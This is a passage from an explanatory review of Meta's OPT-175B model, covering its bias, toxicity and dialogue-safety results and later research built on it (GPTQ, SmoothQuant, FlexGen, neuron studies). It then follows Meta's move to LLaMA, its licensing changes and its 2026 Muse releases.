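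CrowS-Pairs presents two nearly identical sentences, such as "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive", and measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotype. A model with no preference would score 50. OPT-175B was more biased than Davinci in seven of nine categories, equally biased on disability, and less biased on religion.

StereoSet also checks whether the model prefers sensible sentences to meaningless ones, so that a model can't score well by choosing at random. Its combined score is

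L × min(S, 100 − S) ÷ 50,

where L is the percentage of sensible choices and S the percentage of stereotyped ones. OPT-175B had the slightly better S, 59.9 against 60.8, but the worse L, 74.8 against 77.6. The two tests therefore disagree about which model was more prone to stereotypes, and the gaps are small in both.

To measure toxic output, the team gave the model 10,000 openings from a collection called RealToxicityPrompts. The model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each opening, and the team averaged the estimated probability that each continuation was toxic. OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than Davinci or Google's PaLM. All three did so more often when the opening was toxic.

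Much of OPT's training text consisted of unmoderated Reddit comments. Zhang and colleagues suspected that training on the abuse in these comments made the model both better at detecting abuse and more likely to produce it. This is plausible, but they did not train a model without the Reddit data to check.

The hate-speech result might instead be due to safety controls in OpenAI's service, if it had any. Such controls could also have made Davinci's continuations look less toxic, but they can't explain the gap with PaLM, which is Google's model.

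Liang and colleagues found much less skill at detection. On CivilComments, a test of spotting toxic online comments, OPT-175B scored 50.1 percent, no better than chance. When the testers also required the model to cope with small changes such as typing errors, its accuracy fell from 51.3 to 8.8 percent on comments that mentioned Black people and from 50.8 to 24.3 percent on comments that mentioned White people. If the model did learn to recognise abuse from Reddit, the skill did not carry over well to a different dataset and prompt.

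HELM also measured toxicity and gender bias in the text that models wrote during its ordinary tasks. Davinci was the seventh least toxic model and OPT-175B the fourteenth, which agrees with Meta's finding, but toxic output was so rare on these tasks that the ranks reflect small differences. OPT-175B did better than Davinci on gender bias, ranking fourth least biased while Davinci ranked fourth most biased.

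OPT-175B predicted tweets better than any other model in HELM, but its error was 40 percent higher on African American English than on White English. Liang and colleagues found similar gaps in every model they tested.

### Safety in conversation

The untuned OPT-175B was surprisingly good at conversation. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ConvAI2, a set of chats in which each speaker keeps to an assigned persona. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. OPT-175B scored 10.8, close to the 10.2 of BlenderBot 1, an earlier Meta chatbot trained on such conversations. An untuned Reddit model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 18.9. The team worried that OPT-175B might have seen the test chats in training, so they searched the training text for one of those chats and found no match. They also tested the model on an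 unpublished test set, where it scored 10.7.

In a safety test of replies to prompts of varying sensitivity, where lower scores are better, OPT-175B scored .567 on the unsafe prompts, worse than the Reddit model (.450) and BlenderBot 1 (.250). It did well on harmless prompts, scoring .033 compared with the Reddit model's .300. Zhang and colleagues concluded that anyone who built a chatbot on OPT should first train it further on carefully chosen conversations.

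Meta AI knew that the model could produce toxic text even from fairly innocent prompts, and that prompts designed to provoke such text were "trivial to find". It applied none of the known remedies because its main goal was to replicate GPT-3. This was a reasonable choice for a research release, since a cleaned-up model would have hidden some of the harms Meta AI wanted outsiders to study, but it left all users to add their own protections.

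*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, August 2022) describes a chatbot that Meta built by training OPT-175B further on question answering, conversation and dialogue-safety tasks. Meta also connected the model to a search engine and a long-term memory. For each message, the model first determines whether it needs to search the internet or consult its memory. If it searches, it generates a query, selects a relevant passage from the results, and bases its reply on that passage. Meta intended this to reduce invented facts, which Zhang and colleagues had reported as a weakness of OPT-175B.

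Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States three months after calling the underlying technology premature for commercial deployment. The two positions are narrowly compatible, because the site was a research project and the model had gone through safety training. Shuster and colleagues argued that conversations with paid workers don't reflect what real users want, and that a chatbot needs public use to improve. They also expected some users to try to corrupt it, as users had done to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. BlenderBot 3 therefore did not learn from conversations as they happened. Meta planned to collect the conversations and retrain the model on large batches of them, using methods designed to withstand hostile users.

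## What researchers did with OPT, and what Meta released next

### Watching the models learn

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) compared saved checkpoints of six OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, to find out how learning changes with size. They needed checkpoints because a finished model contains no record of the order in which it learned things. OPT was suitable for the study because Meta had trained every size on the same text.

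The researchers tracked the perplexity of individual tokens across checkpoints and sorted the tokens into three groups: already learned, still improving, and getting worse. About 60 percent of tokens fitted one of the groups. The tokens that the 1.3-billion-parameter model had learned after a tenth of its training were mostly prepositions, articles and punctuation, and the larger models learned them easily too. The larger models also got worse at first on the tokens where the 1.3-billion-parameter model got steadily worse, but they then improved, for reasons Xia and colleagues could not explain.

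They also struggled to find text that small models predict better than large ones. The larger models did better even on passages of random tokens. The researchers then generated text by subtracting the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from the 125-million-parameter model's. This produced passages that were grammatical but slightly off, such as one beginning "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great." Early in training, models of every size got better at predicting such text. Later, the larger models got worse at predicting it, while the smallest did not.

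On 74 multiple-choice tasks, accuracy followed perplexity closely, so a small model and a large one with the same perplexity did about equally well. For the same amount of computing, the smaller models beat the larger ones, except for the very smallest. This fits the evidence that OPT-175B was trained on too little text for its size. The models improved smoothly during training, even on tasks that seem to become possible suddenly as models grow. These results come from one family of models with one training set, and Xia and colleagues warned that the link between perplexity and accuracy might be looser between families.

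Researchers could not have done this work through an online interface, and approved access to OPT-175B might not have been enough either. Xia, an intern at Meta, and colleagues got the checkpoints from OPT's authors, some of whom were on Xia's team. Checkpoints are now easier to get. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, a 2026 study of how models acquire language, takes its main checkpoints from the Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo families.

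### Fitting 175 billion weights on one GPU

For most laboratories the obstacle was the 350 GB of weights. Quantization, which means storing numbers in fewer bits, shrinks them. At 3 bits per weight instead of 16, the sum is

175 billion × 3 ÷ 8 ≈ 66 billion bytes, or 66 GB,

which fits on one 80 GB A100. But 3 bits can represent only eight different values, and rounding each weight to the nearest of the eight ruins the model. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, found a better way to round. Their perplexities for OPT-175B on Wikipedia text were:

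| Bits per weight | Plain rounding | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 8.34 | 8.34 |
| 4 | 10.54 | 8.37 |
| 3 | About 7,300 | 8.68 |

GPTQ is designed to preserve each layer's output, even if that moves some weights further from their original values. The software runs 128 passages of web text through the model to collect each layer's inputs. It then rounds each layer's weights one column at a time, and after each column it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to cancel the error.

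Suppose a layer multiplies two inputs that are always equal by weights of 0.4 each and adds the results, and the weights must be rounded to whole numbers. Plain rounding turns both weights into 0, so the output drops from 0.8 times the input to 0. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, raises the second to 0.8 to compensate, and rounds that to 1. The output is then off by 0.2 times the input instead of 0.8 times.

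Compressing OPT-175B took about four hours on one A100. The compressed model took up 63 GB, slightly less than the sum above because Frantar and colleagues count in multiples of 1,024. Another 9 GB held intermediate results for the longest passage the model can handle. One A100 could therefore run a model that had needed five. It also produced each token about 3.25 times as fast, because the chip spends most of its time reading weights from memory and now had fewer bits to read. Researchers are still working on compression, and *G²PTQ* (2026) includes results for 3-bit weights across several model families.

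GPTQ leaves the activations, the numbers that pass between layers, in 16 bits. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) puts both weights and activations into 8 bits so that the GPU can multiply them with faster integer arithmetic. Plain rounding fails because a few channels of OPT's activations are about 100 times as large as the rest. A scale wide enough for the large ones leaves only two or three usable levels for the others. With plain rounding, OPT-175B's average on seven tasks fell from 66.9 to 35.5 percent.

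SmoothQuant divides each channel of activations by some factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged. The usual choice of factor is

√(largest activation ÷ largest weight).

If a channel's activations reach 100 and its weights reach 1, the factor is 10. Dividing the activations by 10 and multiplying the weights by 10 makes both reach 10. With this change, OPT-175B scored 66.8 percent and ran on four GPUs instead of eight at similar or better speed.

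OPT was unusually hard to quantize. Plain 8-bit rounding cut OPT-175B's average score on a set of four tasks from 71.6 to 32.3 percent, but cut BLOOM's only from 68.2 to 64.2. Xiao and colleagues also found milder outliers in Meta's later LLaMA models. A method that restores OPT-175B's performance may therefore help other models less.

Sheng, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *FlexGen*, ran OPT-175B on a single 16 GB GPU, keeping the rest of the model in the computer's ordinary memory. Moving weights to the GPU is slow, so FlexGen loads one layer, applies it to many prompts, and only then loads the next. With 4-bit weights and batches of 144 prompts, it reached 1.12 tokens per second, compared with 0.01 for earlier systems. Generating 32 tokens for every prompt in a batch took over an hour, which is too slow for a chatbot but acceptable for testing a model overnight. Sheng and colleagues ran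 part of the HELM tests on the 30-billion-parameter OPT-IML in 21 hours.

These results largely addressed the complaint that few laboratories could run OPT-175B, but they helped less with research on harm. Frantar and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured only standard accuracy and said that researchers should study how compression affects bias.

### Inactive neurons

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied neurons in OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, using one GPU and loading one layer at a time. A neuron is an individual number inside a layer. When it is above zero, it adds its own fixed pattern to the model's working representation of the text, and when it is zero, it adds nothing. OPT uses the ReLU function, which was introduced as a repair in run 11. ReLU turns every negative value into exactly zero, which also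 makes it easy to tell active neurons from inactive ones.

In some early layers of OPT-66B, more than 70 percent of neurons were "dead", meaning they never switched on in over 20 million tokens of varied text. The second half of the network had no dead neurons. Another 5,351 neurons in OPT-66B responded only to one token or a few close variants, such as "school", "School" and "schools". More than 80 percent of these detectors pushed the model away from predicting the token they detected. This makes some sense, because the model has to turn its representation of the current word into a prediction of the next.

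Voita and colleagues found more dead neurons in larger models and suggested that large models have more neurons than they need in their early layers, where the patterns are simple and limited in number. Frantar and colleagues had also noticed dead units in OPT-66B and thought they might explain why it compressed so badly. Compressing it to 3 bits raised its perplexity from 9.34 to 14.16, while the 30-billion-parameter model's rose only from 9.56 to 10.27. OPT-66B had also been the least stable model to train, so some of its dead neurons may have resulted from unstable training. An analysis of OPT-175B would have helped to settle the question.

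These five papers are a small sample of OPT research. GPTQ, SmoothQuant and FlexGen, which came from groups based mostly at universities, tested ways to make the gated 175B model cheaper to run. FlexGen needed Meta's weights only for its accuracy tests, because made-up numbers take just as long to multiply and were enough for measuring speed. The two studies of how OPT learns and works came mainly from people at Meta, and one of them used only models that anyone could download. None of the five is about toxicity or bias, the subject Meta had stressed when it released the model.

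### LLaMA

Meta announced its next family, LLaMA, on 24 February 2023, less than ten months after OPT. Fortune (2023) described it as newer and more advanced than OPT-175B. Its models were also much smaller, at 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) argues that a developer trains a model once but runs it many times, so it is worth training a small model for longer than under the Chinchilla rule.

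| | OPT-175B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 77 | 21 |
| Training time, in A100 GPU-hours | 809,000 | 135,000 | 1,022,000 |
| Weights at 16 bits | 350 GB | 26 GB | 130 GB |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 79.7 | 80.1 | 82.8 |
| WinoGrande, ambiguous pronouns | 72.6 | 73.0 | 77.0 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 34.2 | 46.9 | 63.4 |

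LLaMA-13B matched OPT-175B on the two common-sense tests with a sixth of the GPU time for training, and it runs on one V100. Its lead on MMLU is less certain. OPT's scores come from Xiao and colleagues and from the OPT-IML paper, and the test set-ups differed. Touvron and colleagues list GPT-3 at 43.9 on MMLU, while the OPT-IML team measured 32.3 for Davinci, a gap almost as large as LLaMA-13B's lead over OPT. LLaMA-65B's lead is too large to be explained by differences in set-up.

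Bias improved much less. On CrowS-Pairs, the test of stereotypes, LLaMA-65B averaged 66.6 and OPT-175B 69.5. LLaMA-65B was less biased on race (57.0 against 68.6) but more biased on religion (79.0 against 68.6) and gender (70.6 against 65.7).

Meta reused OPT's noncommercial licence for LLaMA and again considered requests for the weights case by case. Naman Goyal co-wrote both papers, and Touvron and colleagues thanked Susan Zhang and Stephen Roller, the first two names on the OPT paper, for help with removing duplicate text. The LLaMA team also used the AdamW optimizer, but they replaced ReLU with another activation function and trained only on publicly available data, most of it from a general crawl of the web. They published their settings and a chart of the training loss, but no logbook.

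Access was tighter than before, because Meta now required an application even for the 7-billion-parameter model. *From Words to Watts* (2023), a study of energy use, calls LLaMA's weights "publicly released", which leaves out the application requirement. Meta may have grown more cautious after Galactica, a model it quickly withdrew in late 2022 when researchers found that it gave users biased and inaccurate information.

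The screening lasted about a week, until somebody posted a link to the LLaMA weights on the message board 4chan in early March 2023 and copies spread through file-sharing networks. The smaller models made the leak matter more, since a 7-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter takes up 3.5 GB and runs on a laptop.

### Two teams and one supply of GPUs

Press reports from 2023 say LLaMA won an internal contest at Meta. The Information, quoted by Slashdot, reported in September that many researchers had quit, bitter over a fight for computing resources with a team whose rival model Meta eventually abandoned. Maginative's *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention* identifies the two sides as the mostly American group that released OPT-175B and a Paris group that built LLaMA.

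This is plausible, but both articles rest on The Information's unnamed sources. The departures are better documented. The Wall Street Journal counted six of LLaMA's 14 authors and eight of OPT's 19 who had left or were leaving, according to The Decoder's *Meta reportedly shifting resources from AI research to generative AI for products*. That is 43 percent for LLaMA and 42 percent for OPT, so the losing team did not lose a larger share of its authors. Bitterness also cannot explain all the departures, because Meta had laid some of these people off, according to *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?*, a summary of the same Journal report. The LLaMA paper thanks Zhang and Roller, which suggests that the two teams cooperated on at least part of the work.

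### From a research licence to a commercial one

Meta dropped the screening and the ban on business use when it released Llama 2 in July 2023, and it continued to make weights publicly available through Llama 4.

| Release | Who could get the weights from Meta | Business use |
|---|---|---|
| OPT up to 66B, 2022 | Anyone | No |
| OPT-175B, 2022 | Approved applicants | No |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Approved applicants | No |
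| Llama 2, July 2023 | Anyone who accepted the licence | Yes, except for companies with over 700 million monthly users |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | As for Llama 2, but with no rights for developers based in the EU | As for Llama 2 |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Anyone | Free unless the company earns over $20 million a month |

The 700-million limit affected only Meta's largest competitors. Llama 2 gave almost every other company the commercial access to a capable model that Sameer Singh had asked for in 2022. It did not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, because Meta still restricted who could use the models and for what.

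### Training records after OPT

BigScience, the volunteer collaboration behind BLOOM, was already keeping a public logbook when Meta released OPT's, which Connor Leahy had called unprecedented as far as he knew. BigScience began training BLOOM in March 2022, two months before OPT's release, and posted its "chronicles" during the run, whereas Meta published its notes four months after training had ended. The BLOOM team used bfloat16, the number format that Zhang regretted not choosing, and had only one loss spike, from which the model recovered without help.

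Researchers at Tsinghua University in China published a log for GLM-130B, which they trained between May and July 2022. They used the same less stable 16-bit format as OPT and had similar trouble with divergence. Their log is more useful than OPT's on one point, because they traced many spikes to abnormal gradients in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. Reducing those gradients to a tenth of their size steadied the run.

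Meta's own later disclosure was tidier. In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, sorted them by cause, and blamed about 78 percent on hardware. A rough comparison is possible if OPT's estimated 105 or more hardware restarts are right:

- OPT-175B: 105 ÷ (63 days × 992 GPUs) ≈ 1.7 per thousand GPUs per day
- Llama 3: 419 ÷ (54 days × 16,384 GPUs) ≈ 0.5 per thousand GPUs per day

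OPT's cluster therefore probably failed about three times as often for its size, though the two teams counted differently. Llama 3's engineers also had far better automation. They needed to intervene significantly only three times, while OPT's engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times. The Llama 3 figures are more useful than the logbook for planning a cluster, but they leave out the wrong guesses and abandoned fixes recorded throughout OPT's notes.

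Marin, a project that Percy Liang and others at Stanford launched in 2025, publishes the most. Its researchers describe each experiment and its hypothesis on GitHub before running it, and they make the code, data and training charts public. Announcing an experiment in advance makes it harder to leave out a failure. Readers also learn the reason for a change, which OPT's logbook often omits, before anyone knows whether the change worked.

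### Meta in late 2026

Meta has become less open about its research since OPT. In 2025, The Information reported that Meta had tightened its review of papers from FAIR, its research laboratory, and wanted FAIR to spend more time on products and less on sharing work that could help competitors. Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR, was unhappy enough to talk of resigning as its chief scientist.

A newer group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, now builds the company's main models under the name Muse. The strongest of these are closed. In October 2026 Meta unveiled Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full without releasing their weights. A few days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

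Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agreed that Muse Spark Open was the strongest American model with open weights, though behind the best Chinese ones. He thought it was most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta already had version 1.3 by then, so if he was right, it released a slightly older model and kept the newest for itself.

Lambert's main worry was the licence. Besides the revenue limit, companies must display "Built with Muse" on their products and follow a list of acceptable uses. The terms also cover the model's output, as OPT's licence did. Lambert thought the output terms left it unclear whether developers could safely train other models on text from Muse, but expected many people to ignore them. The licence does allow internal research.

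For its size, the model needs much less equipment to run than OPT-175B did. Meta advertised it for two Mac Studio desktops with 512 GB of memory each. At 16 bits per weight, the weights would need 1,632 GB, so the desktop version must compress them to about 10 bits each or fewer. Researchers tested this kind of compression on OPT.

Along with the weights, Meta published a model card, a description of its evaluation methods and faster GPU code for running the model, and it promised a full evaluation report. Meta did not mention training code, training data or a log of the training run in its announcement. In November it added Muse Ember, its smallest Muse model, which it promoted mainly by comparing its cost per task with that of rival products from Anthropic and OpenAI.
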